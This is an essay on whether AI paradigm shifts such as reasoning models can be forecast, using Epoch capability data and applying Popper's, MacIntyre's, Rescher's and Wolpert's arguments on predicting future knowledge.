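# Can new technical ideas in AI be predicted? Paradigm shifts, unforeseeable knowledge and base rates

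## What does it mean to predict a technical idea?

AI forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to plan spending, regulation and safety measures. The most common method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a line to past measurements of ability, usually scores on standard tests called benchmarks, and extends it. This works as long as whatever produced the past improvement keeps producing it at about the same rate. Sometimes, though, researchers find a new way of building or training systems, and scores climb far above the line. The forecaster then faces the old question in the philosophy of science of whether anyone can predict an idea that nobody has had yet.

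Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2. Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the end of February 2024, scores 126.5. A forecaster at that date could have assumed growth of 6 points a year, the rate Epoch later fitted to models of the kind then in use. That assumption would have been generous, since the top score had hardly moved for a year. It would have given a forecast of about 131 for December 2024 and about 140 for June 2026.

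On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model it had trained with a new method. The full o1 scored 142.7 that December, eleven points above the line, or nearly two years of progress at the assumed rate. By June 2026 the top score was 162.5, and Epoch put growth since the first o1 release at 14 points a year.

### Paradigm shifts in AI

The first stage of training a language model such as GPT-4 is pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The network guesses each next word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word more probable. Larger networks, more text and more computation (compute) led to better guesses and better benchmark scores. Scaling up pretraining in this way was the largest source of improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

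Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers starts with a pretrained model. The developer gives it a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. The model writes out intermediate steps and then an answer, which a program checks. If the answer is right, the algorithm adjusts the model to make similar chains of steps more likely. This repeats over many problems. No human has to judge the attempts, and the supply of training material no longer depends only on how much text people have written. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering.

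o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, on some tests. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a math competition for the strongest American high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem.

In AI, a paradigm shift is the adoption of a new way of building or training systems that changes what developers gain from added compute or data. Pretraining on text and reinforcement learning on checkable problems were both such shifts. OpenAI found that o1's scores rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used while answering. It added that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. Developers therefore had a new way to spend money on improving models, with a different return. A faster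 chip is not a paradigm shift in this sense, because it lets a developer do more of the same training for the same money.

Each shift depends on a technical idea, meaning a method that developers do not yet have, or do not yet know to work at scale. The definition includes methods not yet known to work at scale because reinforcement learning was already decades old by 2024.

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962, but AI developers use it much more loosely than he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes his account, in which a paradigm gives a science its puzzles and the tools for solving them. Scientists work within the paradigm until troublesome anomalies shake their confidence in it and cause a crisis. If a rival paradigm takes over, a revolution occurs and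 the community discards the old paradigm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*.

In 2024, AI developers added a new stage of training and kept the existing ones. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, called it a "major stage to add to this mix", which still began with pretraining. The change also happened without a crisis of the kind Kuhn described, in which a field loses faith in its own methods.

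The largest difference concerns measurement. Kuhn held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them, partly because the concepts themselves change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurability* gives the example of mass, which is independent of an object's speed in Newton's mechanics but increases with it in Einstein's. GPT-4o and o1 have no such conceptual gap and can be compared directly, since both have scores on the same exam and Epoch can place both on one index. Kuhn also insisted that a revolution is more than a period of faster progress, while the AI usage requires little more than that.

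The loose sense is convenient for a forecaster because it allows for a capability jump, which is a rise in measured ability well above what the earlier trend implied. Such a jump is visible only if old and new systems are measured on the same scale. But the loose definition doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as a shift, so anyone who wants to count shifts has to decide that first.

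### Content, occurrence, date and effect

People who say that an idea is or is not predictable often mean different things. A forecaster can predict what the idea will be (its content), that some idea of that kind will come (its occurrence), when it will come (its date), and how much difference it will make (its effect).

Suppose an analyst at a car company predicts that within ten years somebody will be selling a battery chemistry that stores 50% more energy per kilogram than today's cells, but has no view on which chemistry it will be. She has predicted occurrence and effect, and loosely the date, but almost nothing about content. Anybody can still check her forecast in ten years by looking at the cells on sale, and it is useful before then because the company can decline to sign a fifteen-year contract for the current type. Her colleague in the laboratory may instead know the content but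 make no prediction about occurrence or date. He can describe one promising cell in full detail and has built a coin-sized version, but he will not guess whether it will ever survive enough charging to be used in a car.

Predictions of content vary in detail. "Some new chemistry" is vaguer than "a cell with a solid electrolyte", which is vaguer than a recipe. Someone who can write down the recipe already has the idea and is no longer predicting it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his case against predicting the growth of knowledge on a similar point. That point applies most directly to content, but it is less clear how far it applies to the other three, and most of the disagreement about AI forecasts is over this question.

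A forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted that by the end of 2025 the leading developers would adopt some training method that used compute more efficiently, and that the best scores would then rise at twice the old rate. This forecast would have been roughly right, at least on Epoch's index, even though it barely describes the method.

The date of a shift can be hard to pin down even in hindsight. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 is the obvious marker for the shift to reasoning models, but estimates of when progress sped up do not match it exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's capabilities index, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on the time-horizon measure of METR, a research group that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. A forum post about METR's measure, *I'm confused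 by the change in the METR trend*, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March and notes that several models without built-in reasoning also fit it. The estimated date of this shift therefore varies by half a year or more, depending on the measure and how the trend is fitted. The easiest date to forecast, and to score afterwards, is the public release of the first system that uses the method.

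Predicting a technical idea's effect takes at least two numbers, one for the immediate jump in ability and one for the change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fitted four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. A forecaster who predicted the jump but not the steeper slope would have underestimated progress by more each month.

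The effect also depends on the task. Epoch's three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers had focused their training. The fourth measure used WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. A single straight line fit those results best, though they included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. OpenAI's results were also uneven. The AIME score rose from 12% to 74%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 88% to a little over 90%, though it had little room to rise further. On some language tasks, human raters did not prefer the early o1 to GPT-4o.

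It is also hard to tell how much of a rise in scores is due to the idea. In December 2024, the month the full o1 was released, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2 on Epoch's index. Epoch classes it as a non-reasoning model, but its score was about four points above the forecaster's line, compared with eleven for o1. Taken at face value, perhaps a third of o1's lead over the line came from something other than its being a reasoning model. This fraction is rough because Epoch's error range for the Gemini score is wide, from 124 to 137.

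### Why a jump matters more near a threshold

For most benchmark forecasts, little depends on whether a model reaches a given score two years earlier than predicted. Forecasts matter more for capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. The safeguards might be tighter security around the model, or limits on who may use it. They take time to build, so work has to start before the model that needs them exists, and the decision about when to start depends on a forecast.

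To show the arithmetic, Epoch's index can stand in for a measure of a dangerous ability, though it measures general performance and no developer has to act on it. Suppose a model needs safeguards once it scores 140, and the safeguards take a year to prepare. The forecaster of February 2024, starting at 126.5 and adding 6 points a year, expects a model to reach 140 in about May 2026 and advises the developer to begin work in May 2025. But o1 passed 140 in December 2024, so the work would have begun five months after its release and finished about seventeen months after it.

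A slow rise would have given the developer chances to correct the plan, because models at 130, 134 and 137 would have appeared along the way, each a little ahead of or behind schedule. A jump removes most of those warnings. Here the early versions of o1, at about 136, came only three months before the full model. Finishing safeguards too late is also worse than finishing them too early, since a delay leaves a dangerous system unprotected and the early work only costs money. The harm from a jump also depends on how close the threshold is, and the same eleven points would have been harmless if the threshold had been 200.

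A method that developers build for mathematics and code can also improve other abilities. OpenAI tested o1 before release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and reported that reasoning had contributed to capability improvements across its evaluations. A forecaster who tracks one dangerous ability therefore also has to consider ideas developed for other purposes.

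### Two answers

Some hold that no forecaster can give even a rough date for the next paradigm shift. On this view, each shift depends on a particular discovery, and discoveries don't come on a schedule, so the years between past shifts are no guide to when the next will happen. A forecaster could still say that the trend will hold unless somebody finds something better, and work out what would follow if somebody did, but could not give a probability that somebody will.

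Others reply that we can sometimes predict how many events will happen without predicting each one. Insurers can't foresee individual road accidents, for example, but they can estimate the total well enough to set premiums. On this view, paradigm shifts are random events with a known average rate, or base rate. Statisticians call the simplest such model a Poisson process. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related argument from past advances. It lists major advances that led to current language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The list includes the transformer, the network design these models use, which was introduced in 2017. Because nine years have passed since then, the essay estimates a 50% chance of another advance as large within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three.

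Neither side claims to know what the next idea will be. They disagree about whether its occurrence and date can be predicted. The answer depends largely on whether a handful of discoveries, decades apart at one end of the list and two years apart at the other, are similar enough to count as one kind of event. If they are, the developer in the threshold example can estimate the chance of crossing the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If they aren't, a forecaster can only describe how bad an early crossing would be.

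## Why might future knowledge be unpredictable?

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee new ideas comes from Karl Popper, who made it with Marxism in mind. He used the word "historicism" for any theory that claims to predict the course of history by finding the laws or patterns behind it. Marx's theory is the standard example, since it has feudalism giving way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism, in that order. Popper thought that all theories of this kind fail for the same reason. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he set out that reason in five steps:

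1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no "theoretical history", a science that would predict societies as theoretical physics predicts the motion of planets.
5. Historicism sets out to build such a science, so it fails.

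Few people dispute the first step, and Popper said that even someone who sees ideas as by-products of material conditions has to accept it. Steps 4 and 5 follow fairly easily from step 3, so the argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended step 2 on the grounds that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". If we knew it today, it would already be part of today's knowledge. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, and he offered a formal proof elsewhere.

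*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus reasoned from the population trends and farming methods of his day and could not allow for what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. The mass starvation he expected did not come. The example only partly supports Popper. Malthus could not have described the later methods, but he could have asked how often farmers had found better methods in the past, and the answer might have made him less sure of his forecast.

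### The limits Popper set

In the same preface, Popper restricted his argument to historical developments, to the extent that growing knowledge may influence them. He did not claim that all prediction about society is impossible. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. In McDonough's example, an economist could predict the next twelve months' growth with fair confidence, given a particular tax cut in a particular state of the economy.

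This limit makes predictability a matter of degree. The number of sixty-year-olds in a country ten years from now depends mostly on how many fifty-year-olds live there today, and new discoveries will change it only a little. The abilities of AI systems in ten years depend much more on methods that nobody has found yet. This is why Popper's argument appeals to critics of AI forecasting such as the physicist David Deutsch.

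According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional ones ("Y will happen"), which he called prophecies. Astronomers can make prophecies about eclipses because the solar system repeats itself and empty space isolates it from other systems, so they know the conditions for their predictions will hold. Society does not repeat itself in this way. For a similar reason, Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which are facts about one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

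Popper warned against unconditional forecasts that rest on trends, and trend extrapolation in AI often produces them. He accepted that trends exist and that watching them can be useful. A forecaster can answer part of his objection by stating the conditions, for example that scores will keep rising at the present rate if spending on compute keeps growing and current methods keep giving the same return on it. The rest of the objection still applies, because a new method could break the second condition.

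McDonough traces Popper's confidence in step 2 to his belief that the world is not deterministic. Popper compared orderly systems to clocks and disorderly ones to clouds, and he thought the world is more like a cloud than scientists had assumed. This claim about how the world works supports step 2 in a different and weaker way than the point about tomorrow's knowledge does. Even when single cases are disorderly, large numbers of them can be orderly, as with the insurers' road accidents.

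### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man explains, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years because he has just done so. He could not predict the invention without explaining what a wheel is, which amounted to inventing it. MacIntyre applied this reasoning to any invention or discovery that consists in a radically new concept.

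His version closes a gap in Popper's. Popper's sentence is about what people know, but people can state a claim without knowing that it is true. In 2010, nobody knew that a neural network trained mostly on text would one day write working computer programs, but anyone could have stated that claim, and a forecaster could have given it a probability. Before anyone has the concept of a wheel, nobody can state a claim about wheels or give it a probability.

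The wheel story makes prediction look harder than it often is, because a wheel is so simple that describing one is nearly the same as inventing it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay critical of the argument, mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Many technical ideas in AI, including reinforcement learning, are more like television, because somebody can describe the method long before anyone discovers that it works at scale.

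MacIntyre had earlier drawn a more sweeping conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). He argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the subjects of social science lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972) objected in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* that this position would rule out any social science at all. Popper's argument is less sweeping because it still allows for conditional predictions in economics.

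Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but argued that many human events are hard to predict because what they are depends partly on how people interpret themselves. AI has a small version of this problem. Whether a new method counts as a paradigm shift depends partly on how researchers later see their own field, so a forecast of a shift is harder to check than a forecast of a score.

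### Concepts that nobody has yet

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher of science, explained in 2012 why people may be unable even to guess at a later discovery. For example, the ancients did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they could not have wondered about either, because they had neither concept. If somebody had told them the half-life of californium, a radioactive metal, they would not have understood it. Rescher also argues that a generation ago nobody could have asked most of the questions scientists now work on, so we can't list the questions of future science, let alone answer them.

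Rescher's most striking examples span centuries, such as Aristotle being unable to foresee genetics, or Newton quantum physics. AI forecasts usually cover a few years, in which concepts change much less. A machine-learning researcher in 2020 would have understood a one-page description of how OpenAI trained o1, since reinforcement learning, language models and automatic checking of answers were already familiar. She might have doubted that it would work as well as it did. Rescher's point is stronger for longer forecasts, and it would be strongest for a method built on concepts that today's researchers lack.

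Expert judgement is also poor in this area, according to Rescher. When the physicist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan replied that there was very probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Rescher presents this as an expert's mistake, but it also shows that someone may foresee a discovery when the field as a whole does not, since Soddy had described the possibility in advance. A forecaster at the time would have needed a way to tell which of the two men to believe.

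Chance makes discoveries even harder to predict. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill and recovered, and when he later injected them with a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Pasteur then began studying this kind of protection. Nobody could have predicted the date of the discovery from his research plan, because the plan was about something else.

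Yet Rescher thinks we can predict some things about future discoveries. He sees no inherent problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, and he is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does. But he thinks we cannot say how it will do so.

He connects this to a general trade-off between the detail of a forecast and its security, meaning how sure we can be that it is right. For example, someone who looks at a tree and estimates its height at about 25 feet may be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, almost certain that it is between 15 and 35, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards, though this last range is too wide to be useful.

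Forecasts of technical ideas also become riskier as they become more informative. "Reinforcement learning on checkable problems will raise scores sharply in 2024" would have been very informative at the start of 2022, but very risky. "Somebody will improve AI training at some point" is safe but useless to a developer. Useful forecasts lie between these extremes, and how much detail they need depends on the decision. A developer preparing safeguards needs to know the rough size and date of a jump in performance more than the name of the method behind it.

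Rescher holds that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it will be, partly because really new ideas tend to look foolish at first. This is plausible for physics, where the great changes brought new concepts. It fits AI less well, at least in the case of o1, where a familiar idea had a very large effect.

### From an idea nobody can state to an event nobody can predict

MacIntyre and Rescher give good reasons to think that nobody can state a radically new idea in advance. But step 3 of Popper's argument rules out predicting events such as the arrival of a new technology only if it is also impossible to predict such an event without stating the idea.

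The car-company analyst predicted a better battery without naming its chemistry, and patent offices routinely make the same kind of prediction. A patent must by law cover something new, so a patent office can't predict what inventions next year's applications will describe. But it can estimate how many applications it will receive and hire examiners accordingly.

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have done something like this too. Suppose he had said that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that now takes ten. Others would have understood the prediction and could have checked it by watching people move loads. He would have predicted the occurrence, date and effect of an invention without inventing it. It would also have been a wild guess, since he had probably never seen a comparable invention. His difficulty would have been a lack of evidence, not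 the contradiction in the original story. The longer a forecaster's record of similar inventions, the better placed he would be.

A defender of Popper can answer that the forecaster still has to assume the next idea will belong to the same class as earlier ones, and can't inspect an idea that nobody has had. Grouping ideas by their effects helps, because a description like "raises the top score by ten points" applies equally to known and unknown methods. But it ties the forecast to today's measures. If Rescher is right that the questions change along with the answers, a future advance may matter most for abilities that no current benchmark covers. This is a modest worry over two or three years, but over thirty it could make a forecast nearly worthless even if it predicted the benchmark scores correctly.

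### Objections and replies

Popper's argument concerns discoveries that change society, and some critics doubt that society depends on discoveries in the way the argument requires. In *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences* (1975), Gilbert and Fred Berger examine the version that Popper shared with the philosopher Peter Winch and others. It holds that important social developments depend on "original acts" that nobody can predict in detail. Gilbert and Berger reply that original acts, in the ordinary sense, are predictable in principle. They accept that the argument works under a special definition of "original act", but deny that social developments depend on acts of that kind. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), a paper on the political consequences of Popper's view, describes their defence of prediction as emphasising the type of future knowledge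 involved.

The example of the wheel comes from a later book, but it can illustrate the objection. If an original act must be the first time anyone has an idea, then nobody can predict it in detail, because the prediction would itself be the first time. But carts changed the world because people built and used them, not because the idea was new, and a forecaster who had already thought of the wheel could have predicted that change.

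Popper's best reply is that the unpredicted step still happened, only earlier. Somebody had to think of the wheel before anybody could predict carts, and nobody had predicted that thought. This seems right, but it concedes that a forecaster who already knows an idea can predict a good deal about what is coming in the time that often passes before the idea is used on a large scale. Gilbert and Berger also claim that a person or a scientific community can predict its own original acts, which Popper's formal proof denies.

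Peter Urbach, another critic, asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and there is a gap between steps 2 and 3. The wind strongly affects a sailing ship's course, and no captain can predict the wind two weeks ahead, but he may still be able to predict that he will be somewhere in the Atlantic. Similarly, some large facts about the future may be predictable even if knowledge strongly affects history and its growth is unpredictable. Mises Wire makes this point about Marxism, saying that we might be able to know that capitalism will end even if nobody can know all the important developments to come.

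Popper could reply that his preface limits the argument to developments that growing knowledge may influence, and that nobody can tell in advance which developments new knowledge will not affect. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose published account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists new knowledge that they could use to prevent the revolution he predicted. This reply works well against a prophet who claims that an outcome is inevitable. A forecaster who gives the outcome a probability of 70% has already allowed for the chance that something unforeseen will prevent it, so the reply works less well against her, although she still has to justify the 70%.

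Defenders of historical laws can also say that a law holds only under normal conditions. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* reports an example from G. A. Cohen, who defended a version of Marx's theory. If a meteor destroyed all human society, that would not refute the theory that societies normally tend to develop their productive powers. It is reasonable to exclude meteors because they are rare. But discoveries are a normal part of modern societies, so a theory that excludes them as abnormal would apply to very little of modern history. A forecast of AI progress that excludes all new methods has the same weakness.

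Mises Wire also disputes step 2. On its reading, Popper defined "future knowledge" as whatever people will know later but do not know now, so it is trivially true that we have none of it today. The essay compares this to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that there will be any unforeseen discoveries. The essay concludes from past evidence that there will be some, and denies only that logic can prove it.

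This objection defeats the claim of strict logical proof, but it weakens the argument little in practice. The past contains so many unforeseen discoveries that hardly anyone expects them to stop. Popper could rely on that evidence and drop the word "logical". His argument would then be empirical, and his opponents could also use the historical record, including whatever it shows about how often discoveries come.

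Another difficulty is the meaning of "know". Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, defends the view that a new claim must pass tests of predictive success before it counts as scientific knowledge. If that is so, having an idea is different from knowing that it is correct, and Popper's sentence about tomorrow's knowledge rules out only knowing in advance that it is correct. A laboratory may have full descriptions of twenty possible medicines without knowing whether any of them works. Popper would probably have agreed, since he thought that science grows when people propose bold theories and test them. He could reply that knowledge grows when we find out which proposals survive, and that nobody knows this before the tests. But a drug company can decide how much to invest without knowing this, by looking at how often similar medicines have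 passed similar trials.

Rosenberg's standard applies to forecasters too. Anyone who claims to know the rate at which discoveries arrive should be able to show successful predictions made from that rate, not just a good fit to past discoveries.

In a 2004 article in *Synthese*, Lagerspetz reconstructed Popper's argument and defended it against some of its critics, but he also argued that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. This may be because step 1 has to hold for the future as well as the past, which makes it a prediction about the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought it extremely likely that knowledge would go on influencing history. He was therefore willing to predict, from past evidence, that important new knowledge would come and would matter.

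Popper could avoid this by arguing only that if there are new discoveries, nobody can say now what they will be. The argument would then require no prediction about history. But it also would not imply anything about how likely new discoveries are or how many to expect, so a forecaster could estimate those things without contradicting it.

### What the argument rules out

The argument applies most clearly to the content of new ideas. If the next AI paradigm shift depends on a radically new concept, nobody can describe it in advance without already having the idea. But if it depends on a method that researchers have described but not yet made to work, a forecaster can name the method and give it a probability without knowing that it will work. In practice, she would list candidate methods and would have to leave some probability for methods not on the list.

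The argument does not rule out forecasts of occurrence. Rescher allows them, and Popper made a very general one himself. How good a particular forecast is depends on evidence about how often comparable ideas have appeared before. Rescher does give one reason for caution. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains to be found because they know the size of the earth, but nobody knows how much knowledge remains to be found. A forecaster can estimate how often paradigm shifts have occurred without knowing that total, but would be wrong to expect the same rate forever and might get little warning before it fell.

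The date of a new idea is only partly predictable. An engineer can estimate when a bridge will be finished by listing the remaining steps and adding up the time each will take. Nobody can do this for an unknown idea, because the remaining steps are part of its content, and accidents like Pasteur's would upset the schedule anyway. The remaining method is to use how often such ideas have appeared in the past to estimate the probability that one will appear in a given year. Neither Popper's logic nor MacIntyre's story rules this out.

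The effect of an idea is similar. Nobody can work out the effect of a method they can't describe, but a forecaster can look at past jumps and assume that the next will be about as large. Charles Sanders Peirce, a nineteenth-century American philosopher, thought instead that discoveries become less important as a science matures. He observed that an early chemist with a few test tubes on a tea tray could make greater discoveries than a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own day. Rescher disagrees, because new concepts can overturn what earlier scientists took to be established. Past jumps in AI give a rough upper limit for later ones if Peirce is right, but if Rescher is right, later jumps could be larger, and a developer who prepares only for one as large as the last may be underprepared.

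## Is there a proof that no one can predict their own discoveries?

Popper published the promised formal proof in his 1982 book *The Open Universe*. He had already summed it up in the 1957 preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, as showing that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay that uses the proof against long-range forecasts, reports that Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950. If the proof works, logic alone supports step 2 of Popper's argument, and he needs no evidence from the history of science.

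### Popper's proof

Popper was arguing against an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could therefore calculate the whole future. Popper asked whether such a predictor could exist inside the world it predicts. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper allowed the predictor all the laws of physics and all the mathematics it needed, but required it to be a physical part of the system it was predicting.

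For a computer, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a computer always predicts correctly if it has the right laws and a full description of the thing it is predicting. Each step of its calculation takes some time.
2. At nine in the morning somebody gives it a full description of itself and asks what result it will have reached by noon.
3. That result depends on everything the computer does between nine and noon, including the calculation it has just begun.
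4. To be certain of the result, it has to work through all those steps in its model of itself. It can't do this faster than it performs the steps, because it is the same machine.
5. So the calculation finishes at noon at the earliest. By then the result already exists, and the computer is reporting it instead of predicting it.

Speeding up the computer doesn't help, because the steps it has to predict speed up too. A second, faster computer could predict the first one's steps, since it might work through a morning's worth of them in ten minutes.

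Step 4 is the weakest, because a machine can sometimes predict its result without going through every step of the computation. A computer programmed to print the same word every hour can correctly predict what it will print at noon. Popper's defenders can reply that discoveries are different, because a computer that finds a short cut to tomorrow's discovery has made the discovery today, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster invented the wheel by describing it.

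This reply works for what someone will discover, but not for whether or when they will discover it. Suppose someone uses a computer to look for a divisor of a 30-digit number by trying every candidate in order. A quick test can show in advance that the number isn't prime without revealing any of its divisors. At least one divisor must then have 15 digits or fewer, so a computer that tries a billion candidates a second will find one within twelve days. The person can predict with certainty that they will find a divisor, and by when, but not which one. Scientists rarely have a guarantee like this, but the example shows that someone can know that a result will come without knowing what it will be.

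### A device that does the opposite

Philosophers often discuss the same difficulty under the name "the paradox of predictability". In Takács's version, a predictor with perfect knowledge faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to predict which bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb. The prediction always fails, even if the universe is fully deterministic and the predictor knows how the circuit works. Ismael calls such a machine a counterpredictive device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

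Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, hold that determinism implies predictability only by an observer outside the universe, not by a system inside it. According to Takács, they think the paradox arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, the system it makes predictions about learns the prediction, and that system then acts against it. If the predictor could keep its forecast secret, it would be right. Takács replies, following Popper, that once the prediction affects the other system, that system and the predictor form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself.

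Rummens and Cuypers seem right about the box with the buttons. The predictor knows that the red bulb will light if it presses blue, but it can't use the buttons to report this. Takács's reply is stronger when the device detects the predictor's final conclusion in whatever form it takes, because the predictor then can't hide a correct forecast from the device.

Takács sides with the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to Turing's halting problem, the problem of finding a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *Undecidability everywhere?* gives the standard proof that there is no such program. If there were one, called PREDICT, a programmer could write a program A that takes the text of any program, uses PREDICT to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text, and does the opposite.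 When A runs on its own text, it runs forever if PREDICT's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever, so PREDICT is wrong either way.

*Physical unknowables* applies this to physics. Engineers can build a computer that runs any program, so some future events in a physical system are impossible to predict by calculation, even if its laws are deterministic. But the halting problem is about whether a program will ever stop. Anyone can find out whether it will stop within a million steps by running it for that many, and a faster machine can give the answer early. Most useful forecasts of discoveries have a deadline, so the halting problem is less of an obstacle to them than it first appears.

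### A computer that fails only on itself

Ismael gives a simpler example in *The Open Universe* (2024), an article that shares its title with Popper's book. Imagine a computer called A that holds everything people know about the world and answers any factual question with "yes" or "no". Somebody asks it, "Is the word you are about to display 'no'?"

If A displays "yes", the word isn't "no", so the correct answer was "no". If A displays "no", the correct answer was "yes". A is wrong in both cases, and more facts or computing power would not change this.

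Suppose that computer B has A's program and circuit diagram, and calculates that A will display "no". Asked whether A's next word will be "no", B correctly displays "yes". A could also answer correctly a minute later by checking its own records. The question is about a physical fact that anyone else can know in advance, but A can't state it correctly when asked because its answer changes the fact.

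### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert, then a researcher at NASA, turned this kind of failure into a general theorem in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He calls anything that can predict, observe or remember an inference device, whether it is a computer or a scientist with instruments. Let *u* be one complete possible history of the universe. In that history, the device has a setup X(*u*), such as its program and the question it has to answer, and a conclusion Y(*u*), which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

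The device infers a quantity Γ(*u*) if it can reliably answer every question of the form "does Γ have this value?" For each question, some setup must guarantee the right answer in every possible history in which the device has that setup.

Every device has some quantity that it can't infer. The proof puts computer A's problem in symbols. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's own conclusion, so that Γ(*u*) = −Y(*u*), and suppose the device is asked whether Γ is +1. To answer correctly, it would need a setup that guarantees Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is always +1 or −1.

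Unlike Popper's argument, this one doesn't depend on how long a calculation takes. It holds even if the correct answer is already written into the device's program. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that such limits would apply even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and to machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. But he also proved in 2007 that for any quantity, there is some possible device that infers it. This is a mathematical result, and nobody may ever be able to build the device.

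Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. If they could, somebody could set up the first to match the second (Y₁ = Y₂) and the second to contradict the first (Y₂ = −Y₁), but these equations can't both be true.

This framework counts the same scientist at two different times as two devices (Marshall 2018, *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*). The theorem about pairs then gives something close to Popper's claim. Suppose a scientist can always correctly recall tomorrow what she concluded today, and her setup today doesn't restrict her setup tomorrow. Her recall counts as inferring today's conclusion, so the theorem implies that she can't reliably infer today what she will conclude tomorrow.

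She could still be right about most of tomorrow's conclusions. The theorem shows only that, for at least one question, no setup of hers guarantees the right answer. Wolpert says such limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions and not to every possible one. For example, no theorem here shows that it is impossible to answer whether anyone will cure a certain disease within ten years.

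### Communities, outsiders and slower fields

In the 1957 preface, Popper applied his proof to societies of interacting predictors and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, also applies its results to human beings "individually or in a group", with whatever machines they use. The mathematics permits this because any group that settles on a yes or a no can count as one device.

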